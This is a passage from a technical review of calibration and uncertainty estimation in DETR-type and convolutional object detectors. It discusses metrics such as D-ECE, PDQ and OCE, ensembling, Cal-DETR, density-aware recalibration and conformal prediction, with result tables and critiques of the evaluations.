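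*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) accepts much of the criticism of D-ECE. It concludes that training a detector for calibration is worthwhile only if it fixes something that adjusting the confidences afterward can't. The problem it proposes to fix is the overlap test, which works poorly for tiny people in infrared drone images. Shifting a 6-by-6-pixel box by two pixels in both directions lowers its IoU to 0.29, while the same shift leaves a 100-by-100-pixel box with an IoU of 0.92. Training on correctness labels from this test teaches the detector that nearly perfect boxes are wrong. The paper replaces IoU with a normalized Wasserstein distance, which gives partial credit to boxes that are close together but barely overlap. This changes what counts as correct, so the calibration errors aren't comparable with ordinary D-ECE.

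### Uncertainty about where the box is

Some detectors also predict how far off each side of the box might be. For each box coordinate, they output a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimizes the Gaussian negative log-likelihood,

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²,

where y is the true coordinate. (The formula omits a constant.) If the prediction is off by 10 pixels, the loss is 3.6 for σ = 5, 2.8 for σ = 10 and 3.7 for σ = 40. The detector therefore does best when σ matches the typical size of its errors, and it learns to predict a large variance for blurred or partly hidden objects. This is mainly data uncertainty.

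If the variances are calibrated, the true coordinate lies within one σ of the prediction about 68% of the time and within two σ about 95%. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) found miscalibrated variances in a detector that locates objects in laser scans of roads.

The log-likelihood may itself be part of the problem, because it evaluates the predicted distribution only at the true coordinate. The energy score is an alternative that considers the whole distribution:

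E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

In the energy score, X and X′ are two boxes drawn independently from the predicted distribution, and y is the true box. The first term rewards boxes close to the true one, and the second discourages distributions that are too narrow for the detector's actual errors. *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (2021) found that training with the energy score gave better-calibrated and narrower distributions than training with the log-likelihood.

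Box variance is less useful than class confidence for recognizing unfamiliar images. Oksuz and colleagues tested two versions of Faster R-CNN with predicted variances on images that contained none of the training classes. Class confidence separated these from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.94, and box variance with 0.85 to 0.88. They suggest that the difference is partly because the class output is also trained on the many regions without objects.

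### One score for classes, boxes and missed objects

*Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) introduced the probability-based detection quality score (PDQ), which evaluates class probabilities and box uncertainty together. A box with uncertain edges gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the object. The spatial quality is highest, at 1, when every pixel of the object has a probability of 1 and all other pixels have zero. The label quality is the probability given to the true class. The score for a detection and an object is the geometric mean of the two qualities, and an optimal one-to-one matching decides which detection goes with which object. The final score is

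PDQ = (sum of the matched pairs' scores) / (matched pairs + false detections + missed objects).

Suppose all matched boxes in the earlier example have a spatial quality of 0.8, and the confidences serve as label qualities. The 20 confident detections then have a PDQ of 16 × 0.8 / 44 = 0.29. All 200 detections together have a PDQ of only 0.07, because the 175 false ones count fully against the detector, however low their confidence. Developers therefore have to filter out low-confidence detections before computing PDQ, as *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes. According to the review, PDQ also has no straightforward extension to 3D boxes.

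PDQ doesn't measure calibration and even rewards some overconfidence. If an object has an 80% chance of being a car and a 20% chance of being a truck, the expected score is highest when the detector reports 0.94 for the car. Under a proper scoring rule, it would be highest at 0.8.

### DETR and Faster R-CNN compared

*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) compares DETR with Faster R-CNN. The evaluation includes every prediction, even "no object", and counts each missed object as a prediction of "no object" with probability 1, so detectors can't improve their scores by leaving objects out. The table shows results on COCO. The last two columns are root-mean-square calibration errors, one for the most likely class and one for all class probabilities.

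| Detector | Mean average precision | Brier score | Error, top class | Error, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.392 | 0.364 | 0.087 | 0.036 |
| Faster R-CNN without filtering | 0.392 | 0.213 | 0.077 | 0.011 |

Huseljic and colleagues conclude that filtering harms calibration and that designs like DETR, which don't need filtering, are better calibrated. Two problems weaken their evidence. First, most unfiltered predictions are easy cases of "no object", so removing them raises the average Brier score even if the remaining predictions stay the same. Second, the matching rules differ, because several Faster R-CNN boxes may match one object without filtering, while only one may in the other two rows.

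The researchers also fine-tuned the detectors' last layers to recognize only giraffes and elephants. DETR's confidence in its top class then looked well calibrated, with an error of 0.019. But DETR was overconfident about the animals and underconfident about "no object", so its error across all classes was higher, at 0.053.

Fine-tuning only the last layer with a larger weight on "no object" reduced this bias. Larger weights improved the Brier score, the log-likelihood and the calibration error over all classes, and slightly improved detection accuracy. Of 100 versions trained with weights above the default of 0.1, the best calibrated had a weight of 8.6. At least some of DETR's miscalibration therefore came from its output layer and not from the features it received, although this experiment covered only one detector and two animal classes.

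On data from a new source, calibration changed with the difficulty of the task. For ten traffic classes, DETR's mean average precision fell from 0.488 to 0.381 and its calibration error over all classes rose from 0.059 to 0.099. The new animal photographs were easier, with fewer and larger objects, and both measures improved slightly.

Neither detector could identify objects from unfamiliar classes, because both confidently reported "no object" instead. Confidence can still help tell whether an image contains familiar objects. Oksuz and colleagues averaged the three highest confidences in each image and separated images with familiar objects from images without any, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 for four detectors. But low confidence throughout an image shows only that the detector found nothing familiar. As Huseljic and colleagues point out, a detector trained on cars and pedestrians can't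 distinguish a flock of sheep on the road from an empty road.

### Which DETR queries are calibrated?

Park and colleagues derived the predictions that minimize DETR's training loss. For an image with one object, the loss is lowest when one query outputs the true class probabilities and all the others give "no object" a probability of 1. If annotators would label a vehicle a truck 70% of the time and a car 30% of the time, the query for that vehicle should output those probabilities.

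In practice, it may be unclear which query the matching will choose. If a query has probability P of being chosen, its best total probability for all object classes is

P / (P + w(1 − P)).

With the usual weight of w = 0.1, two queries that each have a 50% chance of being matched to an object should both have a confidence of 0.91. With w = 1, it should be 0.5. This may explain why DETR was overconfident about objects in Huseljic and colleagues' experiment and why a larger weight helped. It doesn't explain why the best weight was as high as 8.6, which is possibly because their evaluation required an IoU above 0.5, whereas training matches every object to some query, however poor its box.

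Park and colleagues applied DETR's output network to the earlier decoder layers to see how the model settles on one query for each object. Several queries gave plausible predictions at first, and later layers raised the confidence of one and suppressed the rest. The suppressed queries often kept fairly accurate boxes, probably because they might still be matched to the object during training. A low-confidence "person" prediction could therefore be a doubtful object, such as a person on a billboard, or a suppressed duplicate of an obvious pedestrian.

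Identifying the calibrated queries requires the true labels, so in practice a threshold has to approximate them. D-ECE can't be used to choose that threshold, because it is lowest when almost no predictions are left. Park and colleagues therefore propose an object-level calibration error (OCE). For each true object, it averages the class probabilities of all retained boxes that overlap the object enough, then computes the Brier score of that average. A missed object scores 1. If a dog has one box at 0.9, its score is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Also keeping a suppressed duplicate at 0.02 lowers the average to 0.46 and raises the score to 0.29.

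On COCO, OCE was lowest at a threshold of 0.20 for Deformable DETR, 0.25 for Cal-DETR and DINO (a detector unrelated to the DINOv2 encoder), and 0.35 for UP-DETR. The conventional threshold of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable compromise for these models, but not the best value for any of them.

OCE also has a serious gap, because it excludes false detections that don't overlap any object. A detector can lower its OCE by being more confident everywhere. UP-DETR had the lowest OCE of the four variants, 0.276, compared with 0.416 to 0.450 for the others. But it had by far the highest calibration error of the 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues tested, and they describe it as overconfident.

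Park and colleagues defend OCE by showing that it correlates strongly with D-ECE across six detectors (0.79 on COCO). But they computed this correlation only on predictions matched to real objects, which leaves out false detections in empty areas. The correlation therefore can't reveal a problem with how OCE treats those detections.

### How reliable is the detector on a whole image?

Park and colleagues also use the suppressed queries to estimate how well a detector will do on an image. When DETR's uncertainty is high, its main predictions are less confident and the suppressed ones keep more of their confidence. Their score for an image is therefore the average confidence of the retained predictions minus λ times the average confidence of the discarded ones. They use OCE to choose the threshold that separates the two groups, and tune λ on held-out images, where values between 5 and 10 worked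 best.

The table shows the correlation between each score and the detector's average precision on individual images, averaged over the four DETR variants, all trained on COCO. Foggy Cityscapes adds simulated fog to the Cityscapes street scenes.

| Score for the image | COCO | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, top 100 predictions | −0.60 | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Average confidence, predictions above 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
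| Retained minus λ × discarded | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The combined score works best on all three datasets, but it is much less informative on the street scenes. The top 100 predictions are mostly suppressed queries, so a higher average confidence among them is a bad sign. On COCO, reversing the sign of that average would work almost as well as the combined score. Crowded images could produce the same pattern, because they leave more queries with some confidence and are also harder to get right. The correlations don't separate the effect of the detector's uncertainty from that of the number of objects.

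## Do uncertainty methods built for classifiers work on detection decoders?

Most uncertainty methods built for classifiers can work on detectors with some changes. Ensembling first requires matching the boxes that different members predict for the same object, and the obvious ways of combining those boxes' confidences can make calibration worse. Recalibration needs fewer changes and usually helps more, especially with a separate correction for each class. Nobody seems to have measured how the choice of pretrained encoder affects a detector's calibration.

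### Matching boxes from different members

A classifier ensemble averages its members' probabilities over a fixed list of classes. Detectors return different numbers of boxes in no fixed order, so a detector ensemble has to group the boxes before averaging them. A common procedure goes through all the members' boxes from most to least confident. A box joins an existing group if it has the same class and overlaps the group enough. Otherwise it starts a new group.

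Each group then needs a single confidence. Suppose three of five ensemble members find a pedestrian, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the other two find nothing. Averaging the three confidences gives 0.8, which ignores the two members that found nothing. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) counts each missing box as a confidence of zero, which lowers the average to 0.48. A third option is to multiply the highest confidence by the share of members that found the object, which gives 0.9 × 3/5 = 0.54.

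### GroupEnsemble

Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, use the third option. Their method builds on Group DETR, a way of training DETR-type detectors with several groups of object queries at once. Each group learns to find every object in the image, which speeds up training. Group DETR then keeps one group and discards the rest. GroupEnsemble keeps all five and treats them as an ensemble:

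1. The decoder processes the five groups in parallel. Queries in different groups can't exchange information, so each group produces its own complete set of detections.
2. The method puts boxes of the same class together if their IoU is above 0.7.
3. It computes a confidence for each cluster of boxes as min(n, 5)/5 × the highest confidence, where n is the number of boxes in the cluster.
4. It averages the boxes, giving confident ones slightly more weight, and uses their spread as a covariance matrix for the box's position and size.

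If the five groups have equal weights and place a car's left edge at 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 pixels, the standard deviation is 1.4 pixels. If a truck hides part of the car and the estimates are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, the standard deviation is 14 pixels.

Yang and colleagues compared GroupEnsemble with Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of five models, and a combination of GroupEnsemble and dropout. Monte Carlo dropout ran five copies of one query group, each with different random parts of the decoder switched off. All the methods used a DETR variant with a ResNet-50 backbone. They calculated D-ECE and PDQ, which also evaluates box uncertainty, on detections with a confidence of at least 0.3. The foggy images simulate 150-metre visibility.

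| Method | Cityscapes D-ECE | Cityscapes PDQ | Foggy D-ECE | Foggy PDQ | COCO D-ECE | COCO PDQ | Decoder time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.118 | 0.094 | 0.171 | 0.095 | 0.111 | 0.097 | 10.7 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.109 | 0.189 | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.104 | 0.174 | 18.4 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 0.098 | 0.193 | 0.121 | 0.175 | 0.092 | 0.191 | 53.4 ms |
| GroupEnsemble | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.144 | 0.172 | 0.103 | 0.168 | 18.4 ms |
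| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 0.104 | 0.214 | 0.140 | 0.191 | 0.103 | 0.191 | 18.4 ms |

The deep ensemble has the lowest D-ECE on all three datasets, and its advantage is largest in fog. GroupEnsemble gets part of this benefit with 0.7% more parameters than the single model. It is about as good as dropout, which adds no parameters. Detection accuracy hardly differs, with mean average precision on Cityscapes ranging from 0.378 for the single model to 0.392 for the combination.

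The members of the "deep ensemble" share a frozen backbone and transformer encoder, whereas a usual deep ensemble consists of separately trained models. One model has 43.2 million parameters and the ensemble has 89.3 million, so each of the four extra members adds only 11.5 million, for a decoder and output heads. Five complete models would have 216 million. The experiment can't show what separately trained encoders would add. It does show that several decoders on one encoder can help under shift, although the ten segmentation decoders on a shared SAM2 encoder were worse calibrated in fog than a single model.

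The reported times cover only the decoder. The backbone and encoder add the same time to every method, so the relative differences for the whole detector are smaller. Yang and colleagues also ran the deep ensemble's members one after another to save memory, while the other methods ran their five sets of queries in parallel.

### Why averaging made calibration worse

Yang and colleagues tried three ways of computing a cluster's confidence on Cityscapes.

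| Confidence of a cluster | D-ECE | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, no clusters | 0.118 | 0.094 |
| Average of its boxes | 0.141 | 0.162 |
| Highest of its boxes | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| Highest × share of groups | 0.104 | 0.188 |

Averaging confidences, the standard rule for classifiers, gives the worst calibration. The single detector was already underconfident, and averaging lowered its confidence further. DETR's suppressed duplicates may contribute, because a low-confidence duplicate with an accurate box can join the cluster and lower the average. Taking the highest confidence instead makes confidence too high, because a mistake by one group counts as much as an object that all five groups found.

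Scaling with a temperature below 1 might also be enough to correct an underconfident detector. Yang and colleagues don't compare their method with recalibration, so it isn't clear whether the ensemble's lower D-ECE is worth the extra computation.

The same table helps explain why PDQ doubled. The two rules that made calibration worse than the single model's still raised PDQ from 0.094 to about 0.16, which is roughly 70% of GroupEnsemble's total gain. Accuracy barely changed, so most of the gain must come from having any box covariance. The single model has none, and PDQ heavily penalizes a sharp-edged box that misses part of an object. A fairer baseline would give every box from the single model the same fixed covariance.

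More query groups bring small further gains. Going from three to nine raises PDQ from 0.175 to 0.197 and lowers D-ECE from 0.106 to 0.103, while decoder time rises from 15.4 to 26.6 milliseconds.

### Training a detector to be calibrated

Cal-DETR, a training method from Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-DETR*, takes its uncertainty from a single decoder. A detection transformer can produce class logits after each decoder layer, and Cal-DETR computes the variance u of each logit across the layers. It then changes the final logit to

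logit × (1 − tanh(u)),

so a logit that varied a lot shrinks towards zero. These changed logits enter the training loss. With a variance of 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 1.08, and its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.75.

The formula can raise confidence as well as lower it. A logit of −3 with the same variance becomes −1.6, which raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.17. Logits can also vary across layers for harmless reasons. For example, the logits of a suppressed duplicate change a lot even when there is no doubt about the object. The network can partly adjust to this during training.

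Cal-DETR's other component, logit mixing, is a form of label smoothing. For each query matched to an object, it replaces the logits with a weighted sum of 90% their own value and 10% the average over all matched queries in the image. It softens the label in the same way. If an image contains a dog, a cat and a car, the dog's target becomes 0.9 dog, 0.05 cat and 0.05 car. Ordinary label smoothing would spread the 0.1 over every class, including those absent from the image. Cal-DETR adds the loss on these mixed predictions, at half weight, to the ordinary classification loss.

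The table shows D-ECE for several detectors on familiar and shifted data. Sim10k consists of computer-generated street scenes, and BDD100K of real ones.

| Detector and training data | Test data | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Cal-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, COCO | COCO | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.084 |
| | Corrupted COCO | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.089 |
| UP-DETR, COCO | COCO | 0.255 | 0.264 | 0.239 |
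| | Corrupted COCO | 0.275 | 0.282 | 0.255 |
| DINO, COCO | COCO | 0.155 | 0.151 | 0.117 |
| | Corrupted COCO | 0.132 | 0.143 | 0.106 |
| Deformable DETR, Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 0.138 | 0.126 | 0.084 |
| | Foggy Cityscapes | 0.195 | 0.146 | 0.119 |
| | BDD100K | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.114 |
| Deformable DETR, Sim10k | Sim10k | 0.103 | 0.157 | 0.062 |
| | BDD100K, cars | 0.073 | 0.105 | 0.063 |

Cal-DETR has the lowest D-ECE in every row and keeps about the same accuracy. Its advantage is large in fog but almost disappears when a detector trained on images of German streets is tested on BDD100K. Two of the uncalibrated detectors have a lower D-ECE on corrupted COCO than on clean COCO, although their average precision falls by almost half. Underconfident image classifiers showed the same pattern.

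Most of Cal-DETR's improvement comes from logit mixing rather than its uncertainty estimate, the variance of the logits. For Deformable DETR on COCO, adjusting the logits according to their variance lowered D-ECE from 0.128 to 0.110. Logit mixing alone lowered it to 0.095, and the two together lowered it to 0.084.

Calibration losses designed for classifiers did worse. One based on margins between logits raised Deformable DETR's D-ECE from 0.128 to 0.157 on COCO and from 0.103 to 0.225 on Sim10k. Another, which penalizes the gap between average confidence and accuracy for each class, made little difference on COCO. An earlier loss designed for detectors, which takes box overlap into account, lowered D-ECE on COCO to 0.118.

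### Was temperature scaling a fair competitor?

Temperature scaling raised D-ECE in eight of the eleven rows, even though it works reliably on classifiers. One reason is that most of the temperatures didn't carry over between datasets. Munir and colleagues fitted them on Objects365 for detectors trained on COCO, and on BDD100K for detectors trained on Cityscapes.

But a mismatch between datasets can't be the whole explanation, because the temperature fitted on BDD100K images worsened calibration most on BDD100K itself, where it more than doubled D-ECE. The fit may have optimized something other than D-ECE or included low-confidence predictions that D-ECE leaves out.

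The result changes when the recalibration data come from the setting where the detector will be used. *Correctness Metric Matters* reports that Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to reach a D-ECE on COCO more than 0.07 lower than Cal-DETR's. Cal-DETR's D-ECE is 0.084, so isotonic regression leaves almost none of the error that D-ECE measures. A team with labelled images from the intended setting therefore has little reason to retrain a detector for calibration. Training methods are still useful when no such images are available.

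### Correcting each object by how familiar it is

Density-aware calibration makes a classifier less confident about images that lie far from its training examples. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to each detected object instead of the whole image. It studies two detectors that place 3D boxes around objects for self-driving cars. One uses six cameras and the other uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Both have a DETR-type decoder with 900 queries.

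After the last decoder layer, each query is a vector of 256 numbers that describes one possible object. Beemelmanns and colleagues collect the vectors of correct detections in the training data. For each class, they train a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how densely these vectors fill each region of the space. A new object's density then sets its temperature:

T × (1 + γ tanh(s·d))

Here d is how many standard deviations the object's log-density is from the average in the calibration data. T and s are fitted numbers, and γ limits the size of the correction. With T = 1.5, γ = 0.5 and s = −1, the temperature is 1.5 for an object of average log-density and 2.2 for a less familiar object, two standard deviations below average. A logit of 3 gives a confidence of 0.88 for the first object and 0.79 for the second.

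They also made a density-aware version of isotonic regression, which combines confidence and density into one number before fitting the step function. The table shows the D-ECE of this and other methods. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within two metres of the real object's centre. The results are averages over classes and over confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60.

| Method | Cameras, clean | Cameras, corrupted | LiDAR, clean | LiDAR, corrupted |
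|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.086 | 0.130 | 0.155 | 0.225 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, six passes | 0.095 | – | 0.165 | – |
| Deep ensemble of six | 0.091 | – | 0.160 | – |
| Cal-DETR | 0.093 | – | 0.155 | – |
| Isotonic, one curve for all classes | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.099 | 0.157 |
| Isotonic, one curve per class | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.071 |
| Density-aware isotonic, one curve for all classes | 0.072 | 0.108 | 0.052 | 0.100 |
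| Density-aware isotonic, one curve per class | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.069 |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate curve for each class. The dataset has ten classes, some much more common than others, and a single curve mainly fits the common ones. The measure gives every class equal weight, which also favours separate curves. Once each class has its own curve, using density hardly helps on corrupted inputs.

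A correction fitted on clean data can carry over to degraded data from the same detector, as it often does for overconfident classifiers. In Beemelmanns and colleagues' results, separate curves fitted on clean data cut D-ECE under corruption from 0.130 to 0.074 for the cameras and from 0.225 to 0.071 for LiDAR. They write that ordinary recalibration falls back to nearly the uncalibrated level under corruption, which is a fair description of the single curve on camera images but not of the separate curves.

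Density helped more when the detector was tested in a new city. A camera detector trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore had a D-ECE of 0.101 without recalibration, 0.051 with one isotonic curve per class, and 0.036 when the curves also used density. A mixture of Gaussians, a simpler density estimate, worked almost as well as the normalizing flow on corrupted inputs and took 0.6 milliseconds instead of 9.

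Ensembles, dropout and Cal-DETR brought no real improvement in this study, although all three had helped in two dimensions. Part of the reason is that the clustering used to group boxes often merged neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones and barriers standing in rows along a street. The camera ensemble's mean average precision fell from 0.383 to 0.332. The clustering also discarded objects that only one member found, and it averaged the confidences in each cluster, which made calibration worse in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The poor results may therefore be due more to how the boxes were combined than to ensembling itself. For Cal-DETR, Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the large differences in class frequency.

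### Is the box uncertainty itself calibrated?

The variances that some detectors predict for each box coordinate can also be recalibrated. In 2019, *Can We Trust You?* compared two recalibration methods that leave the predicted box unchanged. Temperature scaling multiplies every variance by a fitted number and keeps the distribution Gaussian. Isotonic regression can match the observed errors more closely if there is enough data, but the result is no longer Gaussian, which is inconvenient for tracking programs because they often assume Gaussian errors.

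Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the calibration of variances with the miscalibration area. For every confidence level from 0% to 100%, this metric compares how often the true value should fall inside the predicted interval with how often it does, then averages the differences. Zero is perfect, and 0.5 is the worst possible.

| Source of the variance | Box centre, cameras, clean |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between six dropout passes | 0.359 |
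| Variation across decoder layers | 0.318 |
| Disagreement between six ensemble members | 0.289 |
| Variance predicted by the detector | 0.044 |
| Predicted variance, rescaled per class | 0.017 |
| Predicted variance, rescaled per class with density | 0.015 |

Disagreement among the members was a very poor estimate of the actual error. This is expected, because disagreement is meant to capture model uncertainty and leaves out noise in the data, such as the difficulty of judging distance from a photograph. All members can agree on a position that is a metre off. GroupEnsemble's covariance also comes from disagreement, so its higher PDQ doesn't show that its intervals contain the true box as often as they should.

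Using density improved the calibration of the LiDAR detector's variances more under corruption. Rescaling per class reduced the miscalibration area for the box centre from 0.064 to 0.053, and rescaling by both class and density reduced it to 0.040.

### Distributions over the edges of a box

A variance describes a bell curve, but the uncertainty about an edge can have another shape. If a car is partly behind a tree, its edge might be on either side of the trunk but is unlikely to be in between. Some recent detectors therefore predict a whole distribution for each edge. *RiO-DETRv2* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for aerial images, where boxes must rotate to fit ships, planes and vehicles. The detector assigns probabilities to 33 candidate positions for each edge and to 36 candidate angles, and successive decoder layers refine these distributions.

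In a test on 114,229 correct detections from DIOR-R, a dataset of aerial images, boxes with more spread-out edge distributions tended to be less accurate. The rank correlation between the average entropy of the four edge distributions and the localization error (1 − IoU) was 0.78. Keeping only the 10% of detections with the lowest entropy raised the average IoU from 0.82 to 0.95. For elongated objects, the entropy of the angle distribution had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the angle error.

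This is a strong result for a score that needs only one pass through the network. But all these detections had the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5, so the correlation doesn't show whether the score can be used to identify boxes with no object in them.

High angle entropy also doesn't always mean a bad box. The detector defines an object's direction by its longer side. For nearly square objects, it picked the wrong side in 21% of cases, which changes the angle by about 90 degrees. The entropy correctly reflected the ambiguity about which side was longer. The average angle error was 26 degrees for these objects and 2 degrees for elongated ones, but the boxes fitted almost equally well.

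Hu and colleagues then used the distributions to improve confidence. A small network receives statistics about the edge distributions and adjusts the class logit. Adding statistics about the angle lowered ECE from about 0.049 to 0.046. They computed ECE over all 300 predictions per image, of which only 3% were correct, so a constant confidence of 0.03 would have had an ECE near zero. The Brier score also improved, from about 0.0113 to 0.0106, which a constant confidence couldn't achieve. The comparison has no version without edge statistics, so it doesn't show how much the distributions help overall.

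Other designs use box uncertainty mainly to make detection more accurate. *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) predicts a variance for each box's position and size and sums these variances into a risk score. The detector then scales down the decoder's output for high-risk queries before making its final prediction. The paper reports higher accuracy for several DETR variants on COCO, but this doesn't show that the variances are calibrated.

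### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees that at least a chosen share of predictions will contain the truth, for any detector, even if its own probabilities are bad. Suppose a detector has located 99 objects in labelled images that it wasn't trained on. Developers measure its error for the left edge of each box and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 12 pixels, they report every future left edge as the predicted position plus or minus 12 pixels. At least 90% of these intervals will contain the true edge.

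If a new object is like the 99 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. "Like the others" here means exchangeable, that is, reordering the old and new examples does not change their joint probability. Data from a new camera or in different weather usually violate this condition, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

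A fixed margin of 12 pixels is too wide for a clearly visible car and too narrow for one in the distance. Scaled conformal prediction divides each error by the detector's predicted standard deviation before sorting. If the 90th ratio is 2, a box edge with a standard deviation of 3 pixels gets a margin of 6 pixels, and one with a standard deviation of 10 gets a margin of 20. The guarantee holds even if the standard deviations are wrong, but the margins are then less useful.

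A box has four coordinates, and the interval for each one has to contain the true value. If each interval can miss 10% of the time, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 40%, so the guaranteed coverage for the whole box is only 60%. To guarantee 90% for the box, each interval needs 97.5% coverage, so it has to be wider. This adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, is often too cautious because the four errors tend to occur together.

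Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, compared fixed and scaled margins on three driving datasets. They used EfficientDet, a convolutional detector, and allowed each coordinate to fail 10% of the time. In the table, coverage is the share of true boxes inside the widened ones. IoU measures the overlap between the true box and the widened one, so it is higher when the margins are tighter.

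| Data | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | IoU, fixed | IoU, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BDD100K | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| CODA | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Coverage was above the guaranteed 60% in every test, but in most of them more than a quarter of the boxes failed to contain the object. Scaled margins were tighter and covered slightly fewer boxes. Ries and colleagues also used a proper scoring rule that penalizes both wide intervals and misses, and scaling improved the score by 8% to 18%. Recalibrating the standard deviations before scaling made little further difference.

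Ries and colleagues used a detector trained on BDD100K for CODA, a dataset of unusual road scenes, but computed new margins from labelled CODA images. The result shows that the procedure works on new data after refitting, but not that the guarantee holds under shift, when margins from one dataset are used on another.

A detector can also be uncertain about an object's class. On KITTI, Ries and colleagues first produced a set of plausible classes for each object, averaging 1.8 classes, and then used the widest margin that any class in the set required. Coverage rose slightly, to 0.77 with fixed margins and 0.76 with scaled ones. IoU fell to 0.68 with fixed margins and 0.77 with scaled ones, a smaller drop for the scaled margins.

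All these guarantees apply only to objects that the detector found, because a missed object has no box to widen. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) includes the confidence threshold in the guarantee. The method first chooses a threshold that limits a loss such as the share of objects missed, then sets the box margins and class sets for the remaining detections. It treats a whole image as one example, which avoids assuming that boxes in the same image are independent.

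This approach chooses a setting that keeps the average loss within a limit, where the average covers the labelled images plus one imaginary image with the worst possible loss. With 99 labelled images, a loss between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.1, the losses on the real images may add up to at most 9. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 0.1. The limit applies to the average over all images, so a detector can satisfy it and still miss far more objects at night than by day.

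The labelled images must resemble the images the detector will be used on, but they don't have to resemble its training data. Developers can therefore apply a pretrained detector to a new task and get a valid guarantee without retraining it. Andéol and colleagues' framework covers DETR and its variants as well as convolutional detectors.

### Changing only the encoder

The direct way to find out whether a better encoder gives better-calibrated detections is to swap the pretrained encoder, keep the detector the same and measure D-ECE. No published experiment seems to have done this. Several make the swap but report only accuracy:

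- *Towards Spatio-Temporal World Scene Graph Generation from Monocular Videos* (2026) compares three encoders in one detection set-up. Mean average precision is 0.10 with DINOv2 Base, 0.11 with DINOv2 Large and 0.18 with DINOv3 Large.
- *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compares DINOv3 with ImageNet pretraining for convolutional backbones, including under a Faster R-CNN detector for X-ray images.
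- *DINOv3* reports strong results on COCO and on COCO-O, a version with six kinds of distribution shift, from a detector with 100 million parameters on a frozen encoder.

Average precision can't stand in for calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

The frozen DINOv3 design would suit the missing experiment, since researchers could train the same detector on several encoders without changing the encoders. They would need to repeat the training with different random seeds and use identical rules for selecting boxes. In Yang and colleagues' Cityscapes results with one frozen encoder, D-ECE ranged from 0.098 to 0.141 depending only on the decoders and how their boxes were combined. A difference between encoders could easily be smaller than that. It would also help to compare the detectors before and after recalibration, because a uniform bias from the detector's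 training loss could otherwise hide what the encoder contributes.
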